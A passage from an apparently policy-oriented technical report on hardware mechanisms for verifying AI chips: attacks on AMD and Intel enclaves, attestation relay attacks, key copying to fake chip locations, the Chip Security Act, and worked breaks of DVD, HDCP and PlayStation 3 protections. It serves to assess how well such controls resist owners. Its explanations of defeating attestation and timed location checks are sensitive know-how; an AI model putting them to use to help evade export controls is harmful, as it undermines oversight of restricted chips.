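Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the server's BIOS, as well as a device such as a graphics card, which most AI servers already have. When an AMD server starts, its security processor fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory, without checking that the writes reach main memory. A team at ETH Zurich redirected the writes to a device it controlled. Start-up appeared to succeed, but part of the real table stayed blank. The team could then read and change the memory of a protected virtual machine, and did so in all 1,000 attempts. It could also make a malicious virtual machine produce the attestation report of a harmless one.

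The Mior team tested one processor, from AMD's Zen 5 generation, and thinks the two previous generations may also be vulnerable. Two earlier attacks, RMPocalypse (published in October 2025) and *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026), corrupted the same table. AMD fixed the flaw behind FABRICKED, but Mior uses a different flaw and works with or without that fix.

SKYFALL, by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, requires only control of the hypervisor. In cases that AMD's earlier fixes didn't cover, AMD processors can leave part of a virtual machine's saved state in a cache, a small store of recently used data. The team recovered a disk-encryption key this way, although it had changed the victim's software to make the timing easier. SKYFALL can also expose the decrypted contents of AMD's microcode updates but, unlike Mior, it doesn't directly change anything.

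Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues at the CISPA research centre in Germany broke the integrity of SEV-SNP in *StackWarp* by manipulating the part of the processor that tracks where a program stores its temporary data. Software attacks like this are cheaper to repeat than interposer attacks, because an owner can copy software to 2,000 servers without sending a technician to each one.

AMD can also fix them more easily. It issued firmware for Mior and microcode for SKYFALL in August 2026, before the attacks became public, and planned to give server makers the remaining updates in November and December. A verifier can then reject reports from machines that lack the fixes.

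Updating firmware restores trust in a processor only if an unpatched machine can't pass for a patched one. AMD tries to ensure this by calculating each processor's attestation key from the firmware version and a permanent secret called a seed, so old and new firmware produce different keys. Earlier researchers had used a voltage glitch to get AMD's attestation keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the seed from EPYC Milan, AMD's 2021 generation of server processors, with software alone. Anyone with the seed can calculate the key for any firmware version, including one with all the latest fixes, so a firmware update does not restore trust in a processor whose seed has been extracted.

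### Why a CPU's key matters to Nvidia's GPUs

Nvidia's GPUs have their own attestation system. Each GPU has a unique identity key in its fuses, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the system. The GPU combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its attestation reports. A verifier traces the signature through a chain of certificates back to Nvidia and checks with an Nvidia service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.

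The GPU can't protect a whole job by itself, because the CPU prepares the data and sends the instructions. The H100's confidential mode therefore requires a CPU with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, as *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) explains. The software inside the CPU's enclave reports which GPU it is using, and the verifier relies on that report.

Chuang and colleagues exploited this dependence without breaking the GPU or extracting its key. They obtained a genuine report from a GPU in another computer and presented it as their own. They also used the stolen Intel key to sign a report for a CPU enclave that did not exist. They then ran two applications without any protection, one of them a chat interface for a language model. A verifier would still have seen valid evidence for both the CPU and the GPU.

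Such an attack would undermine workload verification the most. A developer could run a small, permitted training job under a forged report and a larger one elsewhere, and the records would appear to be in order. A licence check in the GPU's own security module would be much less exposed, because the module only has to check the regulator's signature and doesn't rely on the CPU. A location check that the GPU answers with its own key would also be much less exposed. If the software that handles that check runs on the server's CPU instead, the check is vulnerable to attacks on the CPU.

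Newer Nvidia systems still use this arrangement. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Blackwell, the generation after the H100, encrypts the links between GPUs as well as the link to the CPU. But the verifier in that study combines a report from Intel TDX with one from the GPU. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks the two together for the H100 and for Blackwell's B200. Nvidia's DGX B200 server uses a fifth-generation Intel Xeon processor, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists that generation as affected by the attack.

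Checking the reports together catches some problems. Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* says operators should expect a refusal when the evidence from the CPU, GPU, firmware or virtual machine doesn't match. A draft submitted in May 2026 to the IETF, an internet standards body, covers reports for Microsoft's Azure cloud where a verifier needs to confirm that an Intel virtual machine and its Nvidia GPUs are cryptographically bound together. Binding should make it harder to use a report from a GPU in another building. It probably would not stop an attacker who has the CPU's key and a GPU in the same machine, since that attacker could impersonate the enclave to both the GPU and the verifier.

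Red Hat (2026) said in May that Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, would support confidential computing. Nvidia pairs Rubin GPUs with its own CPU, Vera, which could remove Intel's and AMD's keys from the chain. But Vera's main memory is still outside the processor's package, so the same questions about repeats and freshness apply.

### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD do not regard the interposer attacks as failures of their products. Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption offers limited secrecy against attackers with physical access and does not stop them from altering or replaying data. It pointed out that it had published these limits in 2021, and it declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. After TEE.fail, it said its position had not changed. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5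 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP.

This position is reasonable for much of the cloud business. Rezabek (2026) observes that in a conventional cloud, the people who run the server and the virtual machine either belong to the same organisation or have enforceable contracts. A large provider controls who enters its buildings and would lose customers if its technicians tapped the memory those customers use. The enclave still protects customers from a much more common danger, an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor through a software flaw.

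Schneier disagrees, arguing that secure enclaves are supposed to guard against physical access. Much of the marketing supports his view, since vendors advertise confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the machines. Blockchain networks such as Secret relied fully on this protection and let anyone with a valid attestation join, wherever the machine was.

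Like a member of one of those networks, the owner of a regulated AI chip has the server, controls the BIOS and hypervisor, and decides who enters the room. A contract with the manufacturer would do little to deter a smuggler, who has already broken the law. A threat model that excludes physical attacks by the operator therefore excludes the main adversary that a hardware-enabled mechanism has to resist. A rule that relies on a current CPU enclave needs some other protection for the server, such as a sealed enclosure or regular inspections.

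AMD does accept responsibility for defending against software attacks. Its threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted, so carrying out Mior by modifying the BIOS is within scope, and AMD fixed the flaw. The fix would help against a company that lets inspectors into its server rooms while keeping control of its own software, but an owner who admits no inspectors could use an interposer instead.

Most of the remedies proposed for cloud customers involve finding out where the machine is or who controls it. Intel suggests that operators identify the processors they control, so that customers can judge the physical security. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from particular processors that are known to be in secure places. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes tying attestation to a data centre, because ordinary attestation doesn't show where a machine is. These measures are sensible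 for someone choosing a cloud provider, but they would be circular for a location check on a smuggled chip, because the regulator could trust the enclave's report only if it already knew where the chip was.

### Apple's Secure Enclave

Apple's Secure Enclave has a much better public security record than the server products. It is a small processor on the same chip as an iPhone's main processor, with its own boot ROM and operating system. Since 2013 it has handled passcodes, encryption keys, and fingerprint and later face data. Apple expects a thief or a police laboratory to have the phone in hand, so its threat model includes physical attacks.

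Attackers have defeated some of the protections in Apple's Secure Enclave. In 2017 a hacker known as xerub published the decryption key for the enclave's firmware on the iPhone 5s, which let outsiders study the code but did not expose anyone's data. In 2018 American police forces were buying GrayKey, a device that guessed iPhone passcodes despite the limits the enclave should have placed on guessing. In 2020 the Chinese hacking team Pangu presented an unpatchable flaw in the enclave's boot ROM on some older chips.

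Even so, nobody has published anything against a current Secure Enclave that resembles the run of cheap attacks on server TEEs. This is partly because the enclave has much less to do. It runs only Apple's code, whereas a server TEE must run whatever operating system and programs the customer brings. It also needs little memory, so strong protection takes up little space. If an enclave uses four megabytes (an invented figure) and protection against replayed data adds a quarter, that protection takes up one megabyte. Apple has included it since the A11 chip of 2017, using a tree of checks whose top stays inside the enclave.

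The iPhone's memory is also harder to reach, because Apple stacks it on top of the processor in the same package. There is no slot for an interposer, so an attacker would have to separate the two parts and reconnect them through a device that worked at full speed. Data-centre GPUs have a similar advantage. The H100's main memory sits beside the processor inside one package, and Nvidia relied on this instead of encrypting the memory. An attacker with a good laboratory could probably still reach the memory, but a $159 circuit board would not be enough.

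Apple's better record probably owes something to attackers' incentives. Academics publish attacks on server enclaves, and Intel and AMD credit them for it. Companies that sell iPhone access to police have reason to keep their methods secret, so the public record probably omits some successful attacks. People who only want to jailbreak their own phones can usually attack the main processor instead of the enclave. Most iPhone owners also want the enclave to work because it protects their data. The owner of a restricted AI chip wants to defeat its security features, and may have thousands of chips to practise on.

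A licence module could share most of the strengths of Apple's design. It would need one short program, a few keys and a counter, all of which could stay on the same silicon as the computing cores, with no removable memory. Verifying a training run is harder because the model and its data can occupy terabytes spread over many chips, a scale at which Intel dropped freshness protection.

Apple has not relied on the Secure Enclave alone to protect AI work in data centres, even though it owns the servers and wants their protections to work. In 2024 it announced Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple said that it takes high-resolution images of the components during manufacturing and fits each server with a tamper switch before sealing it.

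## Copied device identities and false locations

A regulator who checks a chip over a network sees only a signature. Anyone with the chip's private key can produce that signature on any computer, so copying the key copies the chip's identity and leaves the chip working normally. Chuang and colleagues did this with an Intel key. The owner of a restricted AI chip could keep a computer with the copied key where the chip is supposed to be and move the chip somewhere else.

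### Which key leaks

A manufacturer that gives every chip its own key also issues each chip a *certificate*, a short file stating the chip's serial number and public key. The manufacturer signs each certificate with a certifying key, so a verifier who knows the manufacturer's public key can check any chip the company has made. The damage from a theft depends on whether the thief gets one chip's key or the certifying key.

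| Stolen key | Whom the thief can impersonate | Effect of cancelling the key |
|---|---|---|
| One key shared by a product line | Every chip in the line | Every honest owner loses access too |
| One chip's own key | That chip | One chip loses access |
| The manufacturer's certifying key | Any number of chips, including chips that never existed | Every certificate signed with it becomes worthless until the manufacturer replaces it |

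Shared keys are convenient because the factory can treat every chip alike. They can also protect privacy. Some login devices share a key across batches of 100,000 or more so that websites can't use it to track one person. But a regulator counting chips needs to tell them apart, so a shared key would be a poor choice even if nobody ever stole it.

If each chip has its own key, stealing one key should expose only that chip, but this depends on how the verifier checks chips. One stolen key can make a thousand fake machines pass if the verifier only checks that each machine contains a genuine chip. To hide 16,000 chips from a verifier that checks every chip in a register by serial number, an owner needs 16,000 keys.

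A register also helps if the certifying key leaks, since an invented serial number will not be in it. But someone with the leaked key could issue a new certificate that pairs a real serial number with their own key, so the register has to record each chip's public key as well as its number. Manufacturers can limit the damage further by locking the main certifying key away and using it only to approve lesser keys, each of which certifies one batch of chips.

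### Cancelling a stolen identity

To revoke a key, the manufacturer adds the key's certificate to a published list, and verifiers refuse anything signed with that key. Mobile networks block stolen phones in a similar way. Every phone sends the network a unique number called an IMEI, and the network rejects the phone if that number is on a blocklist, as Brass and Aarne explain in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024).

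Someone first has to notice that the key has been stolen. Unlike the victim of a phone theft, an owner who extracts the key from their own chip will not report it, and some extraction methods leave no trace.

Conflicting responses can reveal that a chip's key has been copied. If a chip answers from Singapore and then, a second later, from Frankfurt, at least two devices have its key. The manufacturer could also have each chip number its signatures. Two copies that count separately will eventually use the same number for different signatures, even if they never answer at the same moment.

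These tests are good at catching a thief who copies somebody else's key, because the real chip keeps answering too, but much worse at catching an owner who copies the key from their own chip. The owner can disconnect the real chip from the verifier and let only the copy reply, so the verifier receives one answer at a time, from one place, with the signatures in order.

Machines that stay offline are a problem for revocation too. Verifiers use the list of cancelled keys to decide which chips to refuse, but a chip on the list keeps computing unless it needs something from a verifier, such as a new licence. A regulator also cannot conclude much from a chip being offline, because it may be broken, stored in a warehouse, running in a bank's isolated data centre or smuggled to Shenzhen. Being offline becomes useful evidence only if honest owners have to account for it, for instance by admitting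 an inspector when they keep their chips off the network.

### Genuine answers from the wrong machine

An attacker does not always need to steal a key. Someone who knows no chess can play two grandmasters by post, one as White and one as Black, by copying each player's moves to the other. Each grandmaster faces expert play and has no way of telling from the moves who is producing it. A *relay attack* on attestation works in the same way:

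1. A client connects to the attacker's machine and sends a fresh random number.
2. The attacker forwards the number to a genuine machine.
3. The genuine machine signs evidence about itself, including the number.
4. The attacker passes this evidence back, and the client accepts it.

Every signature is valid and the evidence is fresh. But the client is now sending its data to the attacker.

The obvious remedy is to tie the evidence to the connection it arrives on. Most secure internet connections use a protocol called TLS, which begins with a *handshake*, a short exchange in which the two ends agree on keys. *Attested TLS* adds evidence from a secure enclave. In January 2026 Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, with Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet, told an IETF working group that existing systems that attest during the handshake do not properly tie the evidence to the connection.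 Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs*, a response from one of the affected companies, lists Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the other vulnerable products.

The three researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks while assuming that the cryptography is unbreakable. They tested seven ways of binding evidence to a connection, and none prevented relaying, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The technical account, *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), is a draft submitted to the IETF that reports formal proofs that the candidate methods are insecure. A later version of the draft notes that the failures occur in practice even when the attacker has no physical access to the machine.

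Some of the seven methods are easier to defeat than others. If the genuine machine signs only the client's random number, the attacker only has to forward that number. In another method, the machine also signs a public key it uses for the connection, so the attacker needs the matching private key. Sardar (2026) says this method gives no protection if the private key leaks through a bug or somebody else has access to it, for example because it was loaded onto the machine from outside.

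This weakness can be fixed, at least for ordinary clients. In a post to the IETF's TLS mailing list, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, Sardar traces it to evidence that lacks an *exporter*, a value that both ends of a connection calculate from its secrets. The attacker in the middle has one connection to the client and another to the genuine machine, each with a different exporter, so evidence that includes the exporter from one connection will not match the other. Cocos AI has since changed its protocol, and Oina and Miladinovic report in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that it now ties the evidence to the individual session.

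*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a different binding, which needs no changes to the application. During the handshake the server sends a number *Y*, its half of a one-time key exchange. The evidence includes a fingerprint of that number:

*b* = *H*(server's role, type of key exchange, *Y*)

Here *H* is the fingerprint function. The client computes *b* from the *Y* it received and rejects evidence with any other value. An attacker could still ask a genuine machine to sign evidence for the attacker's own *Y*, so the machine must sign only for *Y* values from its own live connections.

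These measures protect a client trying to reach an honest machine from an attacker positioned between them. They do little for the regulator of an AI cluster, because the owner can connect a genuine machine directly to the regulator and run the forbidden work on other machines.

*TEE Anchor* proposes a way to prove which organisation a machine belongs to. This would counter both relaying and physical attacks as long as the organisation is trustworthy, which a regulator often cannot assume.

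A regulator can avoid some of this trouble by asking for a particular chip and measuring how long the answer takes.

### Timing the answer

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a server sends a question and receives the answer *T* milliseconds later, the signal had to go there and back, so the distance *d* to whatever answered satisfies

*d* ≤ 200 × *T* / 2 = 100 × *T* kilometres.

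A reply after 8 ms therefore puts the responder within 800 km if the signal travelled through ordinary fibre. Radio waves in air travel faster, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so an owner with a chain of radio towers could reply from up to 1,200 km away, and a cautious regulator would use that larger figure.

| Round trip | Limit for ordinary fibre | Limit for radio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km |
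| 8 ms | 800 km | 1,200 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |
| 45 ms | 4,500 km | 6,750 km |

Suppose an owner says that a chip is in southern Malaysia, across the water from a server in Singapore. Hainan, the large island at the southern end of China, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply within 8 ms rules out Hainan and everywhere north of it. A direct reply from a chip in Beijing, about 4,500 km away, would take at least 45 ms by fibre, and relaying the question through a machine in Malaysia would not make it faster. Timing is one of the few defences that work against relaying even when the owner controls both ends of the relay.

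Congestion, indirect routes and slow equipment all delay a chip's reply, and the owner can add more delay on purpose, but no signal can travel faster than light. A chip can therefore appear farther away than it is, but not nearer than this limit allows. The regulator can reduce the effect of chance delays by sending many questions and keeping only the fastest reply. A slow reply still proves very little, because if the Malaysian chip's best time were 30 ms, it might be in China or behind a bad connection.

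In some places, the location check allows almost no delay. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there could confirm that a chip was outside China only if the chip's reply arrived within 1.5 ms by fibre or 1 ms by radio. Producing the signature could take much of that time.

Designers may allow for such delays, but each allowance lets a chip be farther away than it appears. If the regulator subtracts 5 ms for signing, an owner who can sign almost instantly can keep the chip 500 km farther away than the regulator calculates. Using typical internet speeds instead of the physical limit has a similar effect. IAPS warns about *dark fibre*, unused cable that an owner can rent to avoid congestion and roundabout routes. Replies over dark fibre arrive faster than ordinary traffic, so a method calibrated on ordinary traffic would underestimate the chip's distance.

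Even with perfect timing, the check proves only that something able to sign with this chip's key was within a certain distance of the server when it replied. An owner who has extracted the key can send the chip to Beijing and leave a small computer in Malaysia to answer the server. One computer could answer for a whole cluster, since 16,000 keys of 32 bytes each fill about half a megabyte. Adding a usage licence would not help, because the computer could pass the location check and collect the licence, which the owner could then send to the real chip.

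The location check is therefore no stronger than the protection of the chip's key. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying a GPU by its physical peculiarities instead, which leaves no stored key to steal. Their proof of concept re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. To be useful for location, a fingerprint would also have to be quick to produce and hard to imitate. If the measurement took a second and the regulator timed the whole exchange, the responder could be 100,000 km away, which is more than the distance between any two places on Earth. Researchers learned to predict arbiter PUFs from a few thousand outputs, which is a discouraging precedent for making fingerprints hard to imitate.

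### What location checks cost and catch

Other ways of finding a chip are more precise than timing but easier to fake. IAPS estimates that GPS is accurate to about 3 to 100 metres, and methods using nearby phone masts or wireless routers to about 50 to 500 metres. Timing is accurate to between 10 and 1,000 km. However, a person can fake a GPS signal with about $200 of equipment, and satellite signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre. For export controls, knowing the country is usually enough, so it makes sense to give up precision for security.

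CSET judged location methods on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author of the study, explained the results to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* Only timed checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. Mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, GPS and network addresses all fell short on security. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios with different assumptions, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed checks.

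Estimates of the cost of location verification have gone up. In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. New servers might be unnecessary, since a trial with Nvidia's H100 chips used servers rented from Google. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Even $12.5 million would buy only about 400 GPUs at $30,000 each, so the cost of the servers seems a weak reason to reject the idea.

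The stronger objection is that the checks may miss the people they are meant to catch. CSET supports them because they produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but says their shortcomings have had too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the extra cost could deter some smuggling, but that exactly how much is "unknowable". IAPS was more optimistic in 2024. It expected timed checks to dissuade most adversaries from trying to fake a location, though it accepted that technically advanced ones could still manipulate the result. It thought adding a central register of chips would make large-scale faking impractical for most non-state groups.

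That seems plausible as long as each chip's key takes laboratory work to extract. A software flaw that exposed every key would let an ordinary smuggling ring do what IAPS expected mainly states to do, and the checks would then regularly give false reassurance.

Inspections can expose copied keys, because the owner has to produce the chips. If a tenth of the chips at a site are missing and an inspector asks to see 20 at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88%. The inspector should also make each chip do heavy computing, in case the owner has fitted a dummy with a copied key. This supports CSET's recommendation to combine timed checks with a smaller number of inspections.

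Neither method reveals who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale. This second argument is less convincing, since a timed check needs only an occasional reply from each chip.

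### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Reuters (2025) reported that a bipartisan group of eight House members, including Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster, introduced their version on 15 May. The House bill would have required chip makers to add location verification technology to their chips before exporting them. In July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification too.

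According to Transformer, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, and other trade bodies asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee that month to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements and to review their technical feasibility first. Another concern was that foreign customers might distrust chips that American law required to report on them, and buy from Huawei instead.

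The committee nevertheless passed the bill in March 2026. It would let the Department of Commerce decide which security mechanisms to require. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's text, which allows a "chip security mechanism" to be software, firmware, hardware, a physical measure or an on-site audit. Newsroom America lists timed location signals and company attestations among the other options. These attestations are statements by the company, which could be much weaker than a signature from the chip.

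The March version has these deadlines:

- Within a year of the act becoming law, exported chips must have a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has diverted them, as far as is practicable with techniques available at the time.
- Within the same year, Commerce must issue a rule requiring reports when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including when there are signs of tampering or faked results.
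- Within two years, Commerce must assess stronger mechanisms. It may then take up to two more years to require them.

The original bill allowed 180 days for the first two steps. Rehman, who has no legal background, worries that the stronger mechanisms might not arrive until about four years after enactment, and also notes that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits. Owners who know the date could move incriminating equipment in or out beforehand. The bill would allow Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user but would not require it to. Without such a record, nobody could check each chip to find out which had stopped responding.

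Who runs the checks also matters. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It presents this as a protection against government surveillance. But a company that sells chips has little commercial reason to look hard for missing ones. CSET recommends that an independent body, certified by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, operate the servers to avoid such conflicts of interest. It also wants one organisation to remain responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however many times the chip is resold.

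In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association described the bill's tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That contradicts what Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's own people told him in private technical discussions. Their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America, which relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his description.

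Both sides could be right, because "feasible" can mean two things. The H100 trial suggests that making a GPU sign a timed reply is not especially difficult. But nobody has demonstrated a way to ensure that the reply comes from the real chip when its owner has had the chip in a laboratory for months. The bill requires only what is practicable, so Commerce could accept signed, timed replies without that assurance.

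Supporters have now attached the proposal to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December 2026. Five days later, a senior House Republican released the negotiated text of more than 4,000 pages. It requires businesses to track their chips to combat smuggling, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The Swedish site Techkoll identifies this part as the Chip Security Act in *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). As of 9 December, neither chamber had held its final vote.

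The defence bill would also address remote access to AI chips, which location checks miss. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would make Commerce require licences for such access. Foster plans a stricter bill in the new year. Under that bill, Newsroom America reports, an advanced GPU would need an operating licence that had to be verified before the chip could connect.

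## What copy protection and games consoles show

The operating licence in Foster's planned bill would be new for AI chips, but entertainment companies have tried similar things since the 1990s. They use *digital rights management* (DRM), meaning technical limits on what people can do with films, broadcasts and games on equipment they own. A DVD player, for example, has to decrypt a film without letting the player's owner copy it. DRM is the longest-running and most widespread attempt to protect devices from their owners, and hackers have broken many of the schemes so thoroughly that anyone can study how they worked.

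### DVD encryption

DVDs used a secret scheme called the Content Scrambling System (CSS). In 1999 somebody anonymously posted its code to a mailing list. Stevenson (1999), in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*, used the code to explain how a player opens a disc:

1. The player has a few *player keys*, out of 409 in total. The disc carries 409 encrypted copies of its *disc key*, one for each player key.
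2. The player decrypts a copy that matches one of its own keys and tests the result against a check value on the disc.
3. The disc key decrypts a *title key*.
4. The title key decrypts the film.

Each disc carries its disc key encrypted separately under each of the 409 player keys, so any one player key opens every disc. Hackers got one from a software player made by Xing, which had not hidden it properly. The studios could have left the copy encrypted under that key off future discs, but an attacker with one player key could calculate the others. The attacker can use the first key to decrypt the disc key, then try possible player keys on each of the other 408 copies until one produces the same disc key.

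The keys were 40 bits long, to comply with American export rules, so this search should have taken up to 2<sup>40</sup> guesses, about 1.1 trillion, but the cipher's design made it much shorter. The cipher added together the outputs of two *shift registers*, simple circuits that each produce a stream of bits. Sixteen bits of the key set the first register and 24 set the second. An attacker who knows six bytes of the combined output can guess the state of the first register, subtract the output that state would produce, and work out the second register from what remains. That takes at most 65,536 guesses. Recovering a player key takes somewhat more work, because CSS scrambles keys in an extra step, but still far less than trying a trillion keys.

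Attackers could also open a disc without any player key. Stevenson recovered a disc key from the check value alone in less than 18 seconds on a 450 MHz PC. Better hardware for storing player keys would therefore not have protected the discs.

In late October 1999, a program called DeCSS appeared on the internet. UC San Diego's *Cryptography in Home Entertainment* explains that the body that licensed CSS had refused licences to developers of players for Linux, the open-source operating system. Playing DVDs on Linux therefore required working out the scheme independently. People generally credit DeCSS to Jon Johansen, then 15. *DVD Encryption Broken* (Schneier, 1999) reported that by November, free programs could remove the protection from DVDs. Users of those programs did not have to understand shift registers or find a key.

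### HDCP: forty devices reveal the master secret

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video on the cable between a player and a screen. Before the player sends its highest-quality video, the two devices perform a handshake. *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes* (2006), a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that during the handshake each device checks that the other is authorised, and both calculate the same secret key.

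Unlike CSS, the first version of HDCP gave each device its own secrets. It still failed, because all those secrets came from one master secret by simple arithmetic. In 2001, before HDCP was in wide use, Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues showed in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* how to calculate the master secret from the devices' secrets.

Each device has a public list of 40 ones and zeros and a private list of 40 large numbers. The licensing authority calculates the private list by multiplying the public one by a secret 40-by-40 table of numbers, called a matrix. A 2-by-2 version with invented numbers works in the same way. Let the master matrix be

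*S* = [3 5; 5 2]

where the semicolon separates the rows. For the example, the public numbers can be larger than one.

| Device | Public numbers | Private numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Player | (1, 2) | (3×1 + 5×2, 5×1 + 2×2) = (13, 9) |
| Screen | (1, 1) | (3×1 + 5×1, 5×1 + 2×1) = (8, 7) |

The devices exchange their public numbers. The player multiplies its private numbers by the screen's public ones and adds the results to get 13×1 + 9×1 = 22. The screen does the same with the player's public numbers and gets 8×1 + 7×2 = 22, so the two devices now share a secret without having sent it over the cable.

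Now suppose an attacker extracts both sets of private numbers. If the unknown matrix is [*a* *b*; *b* *d*], the player and the screen give these equations:

*a* + 2*b* = 13 and *b* + 2*d* = 9

*a* + *b* = 8 and *b* + *d* = 7

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *b* = 5 and *d* = 2, so *a* = 3. The attacker now has the master matrix and can calculate private numbers for any device. A made-up device with public numbers (2, 1) would have private numbers (11, 12). It would agree with the player on 35, although the authority never issued the device's keys.

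The real scheme works with remainders after division by 2<sup>56</sup>, but the attack is much the same. A computer can solve the equations in a few seconds once the attacker has keys from 40 suitably independent devices. A device whose public numbers are just a combination of the others' adds nothing new. Crosby and colleagues tested 10,000 random sets of each size:

| Devices | Chance that they reveal the master |
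|---|---|
| 40 | 29.5% |
| 42 | 77.3% |
| 44 | 94.0% |
| 46 | 98.2% |
| 50 | 99.9% |

The attacker can also check in advance, because devices freely give out their public numbers. The attacker might not need to open 40 devices, since a manufacturer could buy 10,000 sets of keys from the authority for $16,000, a rate of $64 for 40 sets.

Transmitters check a list of cancelled identities, but someone with the master matrix can invent new identities that are not on the list. A receiver could also repeat back the identity of the transmitter it is connected to, which is unlikely to be on that transmitter's own list. If the authority signed each device's public numbers, attackers could not invent identities, but they could still eavesdrop or copy existing identities.

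This weakness came from saving money on silicon. The designers wanted HDCP to fit in fewer than 10,000 logic gates, so they invented their own cryptographic method. Crosby and colleagues estimated that standard cryptography would have needed fewer than 30,000.

The warning seems to have had no effect. Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* observed in 2006 that Hollywood was still relying on HDCP much as it had planned five years earlier. In September 2010 someone posted the master key online, and Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak* reported that Intel had confirmed it was real. The key was harder to use than DeCSS because, as Schneier on Security's *Master HDCP Key Cracked* noted, HDCP needs custom hardware. But the next year, researchers in Bochum decrypted an HDCP link with a programmable circuit board that cost only about €200.

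An AI chip maker could make the same mistake if it calculated each chip's key from a master secret to avoid storing millions of keys. It could easily avoid this by using a standard one-way function for the calculation. Extracting 40 chip keys, or even 40,000, would then reveal nothing useful about the next one. The master secret would still be worth stealing from the factory, because an attacker could use it to calculate chip keys.

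### PlayStation 3: a number used twice

Sony's PlayStation 3 had secure boot, encrypted storage and an isolated processor core for its secrets. At a conference in Berlin on 29 December 2010, bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010), from the hacker group fail0verflow, showed in *Console Hacking 2010* that none of this mattered, because Sony had signed its software incorrectly.

Sony used ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme. The signer has a private key *d* and chooses a fresh random number *k* for each signature. If *h* is the fingerprint of the file, the signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. The scheme calculates *r* from *k* alone, using a point on a curve, and then

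*s* = (*h* + *rd*) / *k* mod *n*

Here *n* is the *group order*, a fixed public number. "Mod *n*" means taking the remainder after dividing by *n*. Dividing by *k* means multiplying by the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *k*, mod *n*.

Anyone can see *r*, *s* and *h*. One signature gives one equation with two unknowns, *k* and *d*, so it does not reveal the private key. But Sony used the same *k* every time. Two signatures then have the same *r*, and subtracting one equation from the other removes *d*:

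*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub> = (*h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub>) / *k* mod *n*

*k* = (*h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub>) / (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>) mod *n*

Putting *k* back into either signature gives the private key:

*d* = (*s*<sub>1</sub>*k* − *h*<sub>1</sub>) / *r* mod *n*

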